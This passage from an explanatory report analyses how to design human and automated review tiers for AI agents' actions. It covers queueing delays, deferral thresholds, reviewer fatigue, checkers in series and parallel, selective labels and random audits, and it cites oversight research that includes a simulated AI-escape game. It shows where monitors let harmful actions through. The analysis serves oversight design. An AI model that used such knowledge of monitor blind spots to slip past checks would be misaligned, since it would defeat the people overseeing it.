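A review also loses value while the case waits. Reviewers can't save up their idle minutes for later, so every busy spell creates a queue that only later spare time can clear. With one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the standard formula for the average wait is

review time × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes ten minutes, the wait is 40 minutes at 80%, 90 minutes at 90% and more than three hours at 95%.

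Sharing a queue shortens waits, but they still grow sharply as reviewers near capacity. Suppose the invented firm has four reviewers who share a queue and can each judge 50 cases in a shift. A case waits about 21 minutes on average with 181 cases a day, 45 minutes with 190, and about four hours with 198. The longer waits are long-run averages that a single shift would not reach, but they show why a firm shouldn't choose a threshold that exactly fills its reviewers' time.

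*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, argues that escalating an action achieves nothing if the average wait for review is longer than the time available to undo the action. The company then has to add reviewers, escalate less or block the whole class of actions. If no reviewer can respond in time, SARC requires the system to deny the action, because allowing it would remove oversight whenever the queue is long.

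Allowing an action when its case runs out of time is sometimes cheaper than denying it, though. At the invented firm's prices, denying an action with a 0.5% chance of harm costs $199 on average, while allowing it costs $50. The firm should therefore apply the same 2% threshold to these cases as it would without reviewers. SARC's rule makes more sense for actions that could cause severe and permanent harm, for which the threshold is much lower.

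The loss from waiting also depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), when two tasks compete for a person's attention, its shadow price is the expected loss from postponing the task that would lose less by waiting. This price is lower when both agents have plenty of other work, because the person can probably answer both before either has to stop. A company can therefore reduce the shadow price without hiring anyone, by letting agents ask early and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

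### Why a fixed threshold does badly under bursts

A threshold set for the average day sends reviewers more cases than they can finish on a busy one. Suppose the invented firm's threshold normally sends up 181 cases a day, but a software release raises the number to 300 for one day. The reviewers finish 200 and leave 100. They have room for only 19 extra cases on each following day, so the backlog takes more than five days to clear, and all the cases that arrive in that time wait longer too. A threshold strict enough for the busy day would leave reviewers idle for part of each normal day.

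The remedy is to require a larger expected benefit from each review as the queue grows. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models this by assigning each review a fixed penalty plus a congestion penalty that grows faster and faster as cases pile up. Almost any case in the original band is worth sending to a reviewer when the queue is short, but only those with the most to gain from review should be sent when it is long.

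### A model of congested experts

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how far the threshold should move. In their model, published in October by researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, queries arrive one at a time. A language model answers each one and attaches a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or sends the query to a queue for human experts. It pays

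- a holding cost for every query in the queue, in every round
- a fee for each query it sends to the experts
- an error cost for each wrong answer it accepts.

The best policy sends a query to an expert only if the expected error cost of accepting the answer is greater than the marginal cost of deferral, which is the expert's fee plus the expected rise in all future costs from adding one more query to the queue. This marginal cost changes with the backlog.

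The cost of a backlog grows roughly with the square of its length, because each query in it waits for those ahead. If the experts finish one query per round with probability μ, the expected holding cost of clearing b queries is

holding cost per round × b(b + 1) / (2μ).

Clearing eight queries therefore costs 12 times as much as clearing two.

In their tests, Saketos and colleagues set the error cost at 1, the fee at 0.25, the holding cost at 0.03 and μ at 0.35. If waiting cost nothing, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right was below 75%. Their formulas give these thresholds for the last round:

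| Queries already waiting | Defer if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

When four queries are queued, the system should accept an answer that is more likely to be wrong than right, because the wait added by sending it to a human reviewer would do more harm than the likely error.

The system starts without an estimate of how often its answers at each confidence level are correct. It can estimate this only from queries it defers, and only after an expert has answered them. Relying on the average result so far can fail badly. If the first few answers at some level happen to be correct, the system starts accepting answers at that level, receives no more labels for them and can't correct its estimate if it was too high.

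To avoid this, the learning algorithm, KL-PBD, takes the lowest accuracy still plausible for each confidence level given the labels so far, then applies the optimal rule as if that figure were true. Levels with few labels look unreliable, so the algorithm sends more of their queries to experts. As labels accumulate, the estimate rises towards the true accuracy. The algorithm still takes the queue into account, so it collects fewer labels when experts are busy.

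Saketos and colleagues measure its regret, which is how much worse it does than a policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. With K confidence levels and T queries, the regret grows no faster than √(KT) in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, a hundred times as many queries would bring about ten times the regret, so the regret per query would fall to about a tenth. If every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better.

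The tests used two Qwen language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. A more aggressive version of KL-PBD, which needs less evidence before it treats a confidence level as reliable, had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set. A simpler rule that treated the share of agreeing answers as the true accuracy did well on mathematics, but on the medical questions its regret was 20 to 65 times as high. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time.

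The model assumes that experts are always right, which is a serious gap for monitoring. Experts' mistakes make each review less valuable and also corrupt the labels. When a reviewer clears a harmful action that the checker had also rated harmless, the system counts the checker as correct and relies on it more in later cases. The pessimistic estimate protects against having too few labels, but not against wrong ones.

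### Deciding who joins the queue and who goes next

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents an earlier model of a similar problem, in which the system makes more decisions. On a social media platform, a checker first keeps or removes each new post. The system then decides whether to admit the post to the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer should read next. Until a reviewer reverses the checker's mistake, a harmful post left up keeps doing harm, and a harmless post that the checker removed keeps losing readers.

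Their admission rule, BACID, takes the expected loss over a post's lifetime if nobody reviews it and multiplies that by a fixed weight. The post joins the review queue if the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already there, so each additional post in the queue raises the threshold for the next one of that type.

One of Lykouris and Weng's simulations used two types of post, borderline ones that the checker could barely classify as harmful or harmless, and ones that were usually harmless. With the weight they recommend and a lifetime of 500 periods, BACID admits a borderline post when at most five others are waiting, but a usually harmless post only when at most one other is. For the next review, it picks the oldest post of the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

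This simulation alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that knew the arrival rates and the number of reviewers at every moment. That rule probably did badly because it admitted just enough posts to fill the reviewers' time on average, and waits become very long when reviewers are never idle. A company that adjusts its threshold to the staff rota should therefore also look at the actual queue.

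Lykouris and Weng prove that BACID's average regret grows at most with the square root of a post's lifetime, whereas a fixed threshold's can grow in proportion to the lifetime. If posts stay relevant four times as long, BACID's bound doubles and the fixed threshold's worst case quadruples.

Lykouris and Weng also found that a busy queue can stop a system from learning. In one example, text posts with long lifetimes fill the queue before video posts, 95% of which are harmful, begin to arrive. A rule that admits posts on optimistic estimates of the benefit never gets a video reviewed, because the text queue is always longer, so the checker goes on approving videos. They fix this with a separate priority queue for types the system can't yet classify, limited to one post at a time so that learning doesn't take up too much of the reviewers' time. The first use of a new tool by a company's agents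 might need the same treatment.

This model, too, assumes perfect reviewers. It suits agents whose mistakes do harm gradually, such as a wrong setting that degrades a service until someone corrects it. Leaking a password does most of its harm at once, so reviewing it an hour later achieves little. The system has to hold such actions until someone reviews them.

### Limits on each reviewer's share of the work

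Many companies plan staffing as a share of the work, for example by having people judge 10% of cases. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove what the best assignment looks like when every person or AI model has a fixed long-run share. Each one has its own shadow price, and a case should go to whichever has the highest

chance of being right on this case − shadow price.

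With one reviewer and one checker, this reduces to the delegation-value rule, with the shadow price as the cost of asking. Even if the reviewer is better than the checker on every case, the reviewer should get only the cases where that advantage is largest.

The shadow prices are unknown at first, so Wu and colleagues estimate them with a running counter, which they call a virtual queue. If reviewers are meant to judge 10% of cases, their counter rises by 0.9 each time they get a case and falls by 0.1 each time they don't, but never goes below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of the counter from the reviewers' predicted accuracy, so after they have had more than their share, they need a larger predicted advantage in accuracy to get the next case.

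Wu and colleagues tested pairs of classifiers, pairs of language models, and a person paired with an image classifier. Assigning cases by predicted accuracy beat random assignment with the same shares in every main test. On medical images from a hospital that neither classifier had trained on, the error rate was about 23% with an equal split. An optimistic benchmark that learned from the test data in advance and had no limits on shares reached 16%. Assigning cases in batches of 100 instead of one by one improved results slightly because the system could compare cases before choosing, but each case had to wait for its batch.

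The method controls only average workload. Reviewers who get exactly 10% of cases over a year can still have a week's backlog after a release, and the model includes no penalty for delay. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so reviewers receive their 10% even when they have nothing to add. For monitoring, a maximum share would be safer than a fixed one. The tests also assume that the system receives the right answer immediately after each decision, which seldom happens in monitoring.

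### When reviewers get tired

Workload can also change how well people review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that when reviewers tire, safety is greatest at an escalation rate below 100%. Each case then makes the reviewer a little worse at judging later ones, so escalating more cases can make a system less safe.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the share of cancers that radiologists recognised fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, or 0.12 points per reading. Suppose the invented firm's reviewers tire at that rate, and 2% of the cases they read are harmful. Reading the first case in a 50-case shift then makes a reviewer slightly worse at the other 49, which costs about $12 in missed harm. Reading the last case affects no later ones, but by then the reviewer is six points worse at recognising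 harm, which also costs about $12. If cases are equally risky, fatigue is therefore a reason to send reviewers fewer of them, but not to change the threshold during the shift. If the cases differ, reviewers should get the ones with the most at stake while they are fresh.

Zhang and colleagues train a system, FALCON, to account for human fatigue. Its inputs are each case and the number of cases the person has already judged. It learns by trial and error when to defer to the person, with a penalty that rises whenever the person's workload goes outside set limits. This penalty is another running estimate of the shadow price. The people are simulated, and their accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve.

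FALCON was more accurate than four existing methods on all four image datasets, by 0.9 to 3.0 points averaged over all ways of dividing the work. It helped more when people tired quickly. Its lead over the best alternative was 5.0 points when people's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, but 0.8 points when their accuracy stayed above 80%. A company should therefore measure how quickly its reviewers tire before building a system this complex. FALCON assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session, so it can't be used to compare sending fewer cases with giving people a break.

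Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe a system that defers less to a person when their accuracy on recent cases falls, so it doesn't have to assume that fatigue follows a known curve. In tests with experts simulated from the records of three real image annotators, the system raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. It also did better than ordinary learning to defer on chest X-rays and hate speech, though Mou and colleagues exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

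Most of the gain on the annotators' images came from knowing the usual pattern of a session. Without feedback on whether the person was right, the system lost at most 0.36 points, though feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern. Relying mainly on the usual pattern suits a company, which can easily record how long someone has been reviewing but rarely knows whether their latest decisions were correct.

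A system that stops sending cases to a tired reviewer also stops getting evidence about that reviewer. Mou and colleagues point out that it then can't detect when the reviewer recovers, and suggest occasionally sending the reviewer a case to check. Planted cases would serve the same purpose.

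## How many tiers are worth having?

A company can relieve overloaded reviewers by adding another checker below them, but the checker costs money to run and leads to some extra misses. Every extra layer was worth having in Garicano's basic model, where nobody closes a problem wrongly. Checkers sometimes do, which limits how many a company should use.

### A test for inserting a tier

Suppose first that only reviewers may block an action and that the firm can buy as many reviews as it wants. A new checker is then worth inserting if

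reviews saved × cost of a review > cost of running the checker + extra misses × cost of a miss.

The extra misses are the harmful cases that the new checker clears and reviewers would have caught.

The invented firm's first checker flags 5,085 actions a day, and its second checker cuts the number that reviewers must read to 181. This saves about $98,100 a day in reviews, or $97,800 after the roughly $250 spent running the second checker. But the second checker also clears nine harmful actions that the first had flagged. Reviewers would have caught about seven of them, so the extra misses cost $72,000 a day. The firm still comes out $25,800 a day ahead, and the second checker saves money overall as long as a miss costs less than about $13,600.

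The second checker clears 4,904 cases, of which nine (0.18%) are harmful. At the firm's prices, a review is worth paying for only when the probability of harm is above 0.25%. Ignoring its small running cost, a checker is worth adding when the average probability of harm among the cases it clears is below that threshold.

If a miss costs more than $13,600, the firm can make the second checker more cautious instead of removing it. Suppose the checker escalated at a lower threshold, so that it cleared only half of the harmless flags and 1% of the harmful ones. It would save less, about $49,700 a day, but it would be worth keeping until a miss cost about $69,000.

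A third checker is much harder to justify. If it had the same error rates as the second, it would save 106 of the remaining 181 reviews, worth about $2,100. But it would also clear eight harmful actions, and missing the six or seven that reviewers would have caught would cost about $65,000. Even a checker that cleared every harmless case would save only about $2,000, so it would have to recognise at least 99.7% of the harmful ones to pay for itself. Each tier leaves the next with fewer harmless cases to remove and a larger share of harmful ones that it could wrongly clear.

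The firm should apply the same test to its lowest tier. The table assumes that the second checker would have the same error rates if it read all the traffic. Daily cost includes the cost of checkers, reviews and misses.

| Checkers below the reviewers | Reviews needed | Harmful actions stopped | Daily cost | Stopped with only 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 80 | $2,200,000 | Fewer than 1 |
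| First only | 5,085 | 72 | $382,000 | 3 |
| Second only | 2,088 | 72 | $327,000 | 7 |
| Both | 181 | 65 | $356,000 | 65 |

When the firm can buy as many reviews as it wants, using the second checker alone is cheapest. Putting the first checker in front of it saves about $43,000 in reviews and calls but raises the cost of misses by $72,000.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise 80% of harmful actions regardless of how common harm is among the cases they review. If their success rate instead varied with prevalence as the radiologists' did, from 70% when harm is rare to 88% when it is common, they would stop 63 of the 90 harmful actions if they reviewed all the first checker's flags, but 71 of the 81 that remain if the second checker filtered those flags first. The second checker would then reduce the number of missed harmful actions as well as the number of reviews.

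### When reviews are scarce

The last column of the table shows that the firm needs both checkers when it can review only 200 cases a day. The second checker clears nine harmful actions, but this hardly matters because reviewers picking flags at random would have reached almost none of them. At this review capacity, the second checker prevents about $620,000 of harm a day and is worth using no matter how much a miss costs.

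The test still works if the cost of a review includes its shadow price. A randomly chosen flag from the first checker has a 1.8% chance of being harmful, so reviewing it prevents about $142 of harm on average. Each review that the second checker saves is therefore worth about $142 rather than the $20 wage.

Comparing the second checker with random picking may overstate its value. If the first checker ranked its flags and 40 of the top 200 were harmful, reviewers could stop 32 harmful actions without a second checker. Adding the second checker would then stop about 33 more, worth around $330,000 a day. A company should therefore find out how well its present checker ranks cases before buying another tier.

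### Checkers in series and in parallel

When checkers may block by themselves, the firm must also decide who has to agree to a block. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied a similar choice for organisations that accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, two evaluators work in series, and the organisation accepts a project only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, they work in parallel, and approval from either one is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

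When later tiers can only clear flags, the system blocks an action only if every tier flags it. Blocking an action therefore corresponds to accepting a project, and a harmful action corresponds to a good project, because harmful actions are the ones the system should block. Rejecting a good project is a miss, and accepting a bad one is a false alarm. Putting checkers in series cuts false alarms but raises misses, as happened with the two stages of Claude Code's auto mode. If every checker must instead approve an action before it can run, the correspondence is reversed, and putting checkers in series cuts misses but raises false alarms.

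Two checkers that each catch 90% of harmful actions and flag 5% of harmless ones, with unrelated errors, can be combined in series or in parallel. In series, the system blocks an action only if both flag it, so it misses 19% of harmful actions and blocks 0.25% of harmless ones. In parallel, either checker can block an action, so the system misses only 1% of harmful actions but blocks 9.75% of harmless ones. At the invented firm's prices, with one action in a thousand harmful, misses and wrongful blocks cost about $240,000 a day in series and almost $2 million in parallel. If one action in ten were harmful, parallel would be far cheaper.

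Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive the best number of levels in a series. Let t be the share of harmful actions that each checker flags, f its false-alarm rate, p the prevalence, B the cost of a wrongful block and M the cost of a miss. If running the checkers costs almost nothing, their formula becomes

best number = ln(β × ln f / ln t) / ln(t/f), where β = (1 − p)B / (pM).

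For the two checkers above, the formula gives 2.2, and comparing whole numbers confirms that two is best. The answer changes with the stakes and the error rates:

| Change | Best number in series |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A miss costs $1,000 instead of $10,000 | 3 |
| A miss costs $200,000 | 1 |
| One action in ten is harmful | 1 |
| Each checker misses 1% instead of 10% | 3 |
| Each checker's false-alarm rate is 0.1% instead of 5% | 1 |

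More dangerous actions call for fewer checkers in series, because each checker is another chance to clear something harmful, even though adding one sounds like adding protection. Sah and Stiglitz also prove that higher running costs reduce the best number of levels.

Checkers can also form a committee, in which every member judges every case and the system blocks an action if enough of them flag it. With five such checkers and three flags needed to block, the committee would miss 0.9% of harmful actions and block 0.12% of harmless ones. Even at $0.05 a check, the invented firm's total cost would be about $57,000 a day, compared with $245,000 for two checkers in series. A note on this research, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, likewise finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

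Sah and Stiglitz point out that a large enough committee would make no mistakes, and that organisations fall short because evaluation is expensive. Automatic checks are cheap, so cost is a weaker obstacle in monitoring. The larger obstacle is that their result assumes that members' errors are unrelated.

### When tiers make the same mistakes

Two language models trained on similar data may flag the same harmless command. Suppose the invented firm's second checker has a false-alarm rate of 2% on everyday traffic but 20% on harmless actions that the first checker has flagged. Reviewers would then receive 1,080 cases a day instead of 181. If the firm could buy enough reviews to cover every case, the second checker's net benefit would fall from $25,800 to $7,800. With only 200 reviews a day, reviewers picking cases at random would stop 12 harmful actions instead of 65.

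The next table shows how shared errors affect each arrangement. Each checker again catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones. In the last two columns, all the checkers give the same verdict on a random half of cases and judge the other half independently.

| Arrangement | Misses, unrelated errors | False alarms, unrelated errors | Misses, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
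|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Two in series | 19% | 0.25% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Three in series | 27% | 0.01% | 18.6% | 2.5% |
| Two in parallel | 1% | 9.75% | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Three of five must flag | 0.9% | 0.12% | 5.4% | 2.6% |

A third checker in series cuts false alarms to a twentieth of the level with two checkers, provided their errors are unrelated. If half of their verdicts are shared, the third checker barely reduces false alarms, and adding more can't bring the rate below 2.5%. Misses still rise with every tier. The committee also loses most of its advantage when verdicts are shared.

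Checkers in a series miss fewer harmful actions when they share errors than when their errors are independent, because the second tends to agree with the first about harmful actions as well as harmless ones. This benefit matters little, since two checkers that always agreed would be no better than one. A company should therefore test a proposed tier on the cases that the tier below actually escalates, and prefer one that uses different information or a different method from that tier.

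### What delay does to the number of tiers

In *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages*, Chen and Suen (2015) add delay to Garicano's model. Each time a problem moves up a level, the firm loses a fixed share of the problem's value. As this share rises, the best number of layers either stays the same or falls, one layer at a time. The remaining employees learn more, especially those at the bottom, because a problem solved there causes no delay.

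They tested the prediction on Colombian factories between 1981 and 1991. They assumed that exporters lose more from slow decisions, since foreign demand can change while goods are in transit. The average factory had about 2.5 layers. Allowing for size, productivity and other differences, exporters had 0.02 fewer layers in a simple comparison. The gap was 0.2 layers when they used the share of exporters among similar nearby firms to predict which firms would export. Both results support the theory, but one is nearly nine times the other, and exporting is only a rough measure of the cost of delay.

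In monitoring, an extra tier can shorten waits, because a checker is much faster than a person. Suppose the second checker takes ten seconds per case and a review takes half an hour, including the time in the queue. If reviewers could keep up with all 5,085 flags, the flagged actions would wait a total of about 2,540 hours a day. With the second checker, the total is about 105 hours, 14 for the checks and 90 for the reviews.

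Chen and Suen's result applies better to a second level of human reviewers, as when junior reviewers pass difficult cases to senior ones. Those cases wait in two queues, so if delay is harmful, the company may do better to train the junior reviewers to settle more cases themselves.

### Experiments with three tiers

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) tests whether it is worthwhile to add a small language model below a larger one and a human expert. The small model answers each question first. If its confidence is too low, the larger model answers, and if the system is still too uncertain, the question goes to the expert. The system adjusts its thresholds using the expert's answers. Its total penalty is the sum of the penalties for wrong answers, the computing costs, and a penalty for each question sent to the expert,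 set at a tenth of the penalty for an error.

Two simpler systems each used a single model that could also ask the expert. Over 1,000 questions, the three-tier system had a lower total penalty than both on two sets of school science questions and one set of medical questions. On MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, the benefit was unclear.

The likely reason is that nothing reliably showed which of the small model's medical answers were wrong. On the easier science questions, having the larger model check the small model's answers more than doubled the accuracy gained per unit of cost, compared with switching to the larger model. On MedQA, the same method made no clear difference. The experiment also overstates how well human reviewers would perform, because it used the answer key as the "expert", which was never wrong.

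*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with up to three tiers of language models that play medical roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. An agent at any tier can recommend escalation, and the tier above can accept or refuse. A final agent reads all the opinions before deciding, so a higher tier doesn't simply overrule a lower one.

The full system was more than 3% safer than versions in which every agent had the same tier's role. In another test, removing the three first-tier agents did the most damage and removing the single third-tier agent did the least. That could mean the first tier is the most important, or that losing three agents is worse than losing one. The scores are also hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues describe a lower score on this benchmark as safer, yet their results treat higher scores as better.

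They also varied which model ran in each tier. Putting the strongest model at the bottom and the weakest at the top was nearly as safe as using the strongest in every tier, while the opposite order was less safe. This fits the argument that higher tiers can't correct errors that never reach them. But it doesn't show that a company should put its most expensive checker first, because the medical benchmarks are full of difficult cases, whereas the invented firm's first tier reads 100,000 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless.

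More agents helped only up to a point. On a set of medical triage questions, accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, then fell slightly. Simple majority voting levelled off at about 63% after three or four agents. Kim and colleagues reported the best arrangement they found for each number of agents, which probably makes the tiered system look better than it would on new questions. On sample cases from five benchmarks, the tiered system cost about six times as much as asking one model directly and took more than five times as long.

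The system often sent cases to human review when its last agent was confident. It had rated most of the cases with confidence above 90% as high or critical risk. There can be good reason to involve a doctor even when an agent is highly confident that a patient is in danger. Similarly, some companies send every irreversible action to a person, whatever its score.

In a study with six doctors and 20 triage cases, adding the doctors' feedback raised the system's correct answers from eight (40%) to 12 (60%). The doctors alone averaged 51.8%. The feedback didn't make any correct answers wrong, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. The doctors agreed moderately about when human review was necessary, but hardly at all about whether the system's final recommendations were appropriate.

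### Chains of overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) also calculates a best number of steps, but for a different kind of chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one. The tiers of a monitoring cascade all judge the same agent's actions, and nobody has to trust that agent at the end.

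Every step in the paper's chain has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the gap in ability is smaller, but it also creates more places to fail. In one of the paper's examples, the calculated chance of success is 15% with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three.

To estimate the chances for single steps, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and rated the players as in chess. They then calculated how well the best chain would do against a model 400 rating points stronger than the first overseer:

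| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The best number of steps rose with the gap in ability in three of the games. In the code game, however, two steps were best only for a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for large gaps.

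Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. They calculated the results for longer chains by assuming that the steps' outcomes were independent, and they acknowledge that real steps may affect one another. Their work therefore supports the general idea that adding steps can backfire, but it can't show how many checkers a monitoring system needs.

### Beyond three tiers

There is very little evidence for using more than three tiers. Kim and colleagues stopped at three tiers of agents, and Fanconi and van der Schaar's third tier was an answer key. Claude Code's auto mode arguably has four tiers, counting the fixed rules at the bottom and the user at the top. But Anthropic's comparison of one stage with two covered only the model checks in the middle. None of these experiments compared three tiers with four on the same cases.

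## How can anyone tell what the lower tiers missed?

The invented firm's checkers clear about 99,800 actions a day, and 19 of those are harmful. A real firm would not know how many were harmful, because its reviewers would judge only the 181 cases that reached them.

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come to court or committed another crime. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evidence for judging a new way of making decisions comes from decisions made the old way.

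### How misses can grow while the records improve

Suppose the firm raises its first checker's threshold. The checker now flags 2% of harmless actions instead of 5%, but only 60% of harmful ones instead of 90%.

| Per day | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewers read | 181 | 94 |
| Share of those that are harmful | 45% | 57% |
| Harmful actions reviewers stop | 65 | 43 |
| Harmful actions the checkers clear | 19 | 46 |

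The firm can estimate every row here except the last. Reviewers have half as much to read, and a larger share of it is worth reading. The fall from 65 to 43 should worry the firm, but it could equally mean that the agents have become safer.

Training a checker on reviewers' verdicts can do more damage than this. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies a similar problem in heart disease. Doctors give an invasive test of the coronary arteries only to patients they already suspect of having a blockage. Three models learned from tested patients' electrocardiograms to predict who would need a stent or bypass. They ranked tested patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUROC for predicting serious heart events within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. A heart event is only a rough sign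 of a missed diagnosis, so the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing.

The likely reason is that some heart disease doesn't show on an electrocardiogram. Doctors test a patient with a normal trace only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms. Tested patients with normal traces therefore have heart disease unusually often, and the models learn a link between normal traces and disease that doesn't hold for untested patients.

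The same thing could happen in monitoring. Suppose 1% of ordinary-looking actions are harmful, and reviewers see them only when a user complains. If users complain about half of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones, about half of the ordinary-looking actions in the review records will be harmful. A checker trained on those records could learn that looking ordinary is a warning sign.

Models trained only on kinds of heart disease that show clearly on the trace did much better on untested patients, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. A company could similarly train each checker only on kinds of harm visible in what it reads.

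Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are rare in it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here. Weighting can't help with a kind of case that reviewers never see. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) therefore recommends making decisions partly at random, so that every case has a chance of getting a label, and then correcting for the differences in those chances.

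*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a partial substitute. When several people decide similar cases by different standards, a case that goes unlabeled under one person might have been labeled under another. A company could split its traffic at random between a strict and a lenient version of a checker. The strict version's extra escalations would show what the lenient one misses, but not what both miss.

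### How early trust cuts off the evidence

Suppose the firm's agents get a new tool, and 10% of its uses are harmful. The firm sends the first five uses to reviewers and will stop if all five are harmless, which has a 59% chance of happening. In that case, the firm lets the checker clear every later use, gets no more verdicts from reviewers, and goes on believing that the tool is safe. If any of the five is harmful, the firm keeps sending uses to reviewers, and its estimate of the share that are harmful moves towards 10%. The firm's rule therefore corrects too much suspicion but not too much trust.

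Saketos and colleagues measured this effect by running a version of their system that used the average result so far as its estimate. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. The runs that sent fewer questions to experts generally did worse. A version that used pessimistic estimates showed no such pattern.

After five clean reviews, the harm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, so a cautious firm would keep reviewing. But reviews stop being worthwhile only when the rate is below 0.25%, and showing that it is that low would take about 1,200 clean reviews, or six days of the reviewers' time.

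### What random audits find

An audit sample is a set of cases sent to review at random, whatever their score. How quickly the firm finds a miss this way depends on which checker's decisions it audits.

| Cleared by | Cases a day | Harmful among them | Time to find one with 50 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker | 94,915 | 10 | About 190 days |
| Second checker | 4,904 | 9 | About 11 days |

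These times assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful case they audit. If they recognise 80%, the waits are about 237 and 14 days.

Even with perfect reviewers, the estimates would be rough. After 90 days of auditing the second checker, the firm would have found about eight misses. It could conclude only that the checker clears between four and 17 harmful actions a day.

Audits that find no harm can also show that missed cases are rare, but only if there are many audits. If a share q of the cleared cases is harmful, the chance that n random audits all find no harm is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 cleared cases is harmful therefore takes 30,000 audits that find no harm. At 50 audits a day, this would take 600 days and cost $600,000. Even then, the first checker could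 still be clearing nine harmful actions a day, nearly a tenth of all harmful actions.

Deliberate tests are faster. If the firm gave the first checker 300 actions it knew were harmful, it could measure the miss rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. But the result would cover only the kinds of harm somebody had thought to include.

### Auditing where misses are more likely

Stratified sampling divides the cleared actions into groups and audits some groups more heavily. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring actions that the first checker clears contain six of its ten misses, and the other 89,915 contain four. If the firm audits 40 actions from the top group and ten from the rest each day, it will find a miss about every 21 days instead of every 190.

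The firm then has to reweight the results, because it audited the groups at different rates. Each audited case represents 125 cases in the top group and about 9,000 in the rest. Over 100 days, one miss found in the top group adds about one miss a day to the estimate, and one found in the rest adds 90. This makes the estimate very unstable for low-scoring cases, where the checker is most confident and silent errors are hardest to find.

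The second checker can also look for harmful actions that the first one missed. For $125 a day it could check 2,500 random actions that the first checker had cleared. If its error rates on ordinary traffic held, it would flag about 50 of them, and reviewers would find a harmful one among those flags about every four days. The harmful actions that got past the first checker are probably harder to recognise, so the real wait would be longer. This search also can't find anything that both checkers miss, so the firm would still need some purely random audits.

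### How much review time audits deserve

An audit seldom prevents enough harm to cover its cost. Auditing an action that the second checker cleared costs $20 and prevents about $15 of harm on average. For an action that the first checker cleared, the average harm prevented is under a dollar. Audits are valuable mainly because they can show that a checker has got worse.

If an update made the second checker clear half of the harmful actions it receives instead of a tenth, reviewers would stop 36 harmful actions a day instead of 65. That drop could also mean the agents had improved, but 50 audits a day of the second checker's decisions would find about five misses in two weeks instead of one. The faulty update would cost about $288,000 a day in harm that reviewers would otherwise have prevented, while the audits would cost $1,000 a day.

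Fifty audits would take a quarter of the reviewers' time, but the 181 escalated cases leave time for only 19. Audits can wait, so reviewers can do those 19 in quiet periods without delaying urgent cases. The effect of doing all 50 depends on who may block an action. If only a person may, reviewers would have to leave 31 escalated cases unread, which would let about 11 more harmful actions through each day. If checkers may block, the firm would do better to block most of the 181 cases without a review even if it did no audits, and that would free plenty of time for them.

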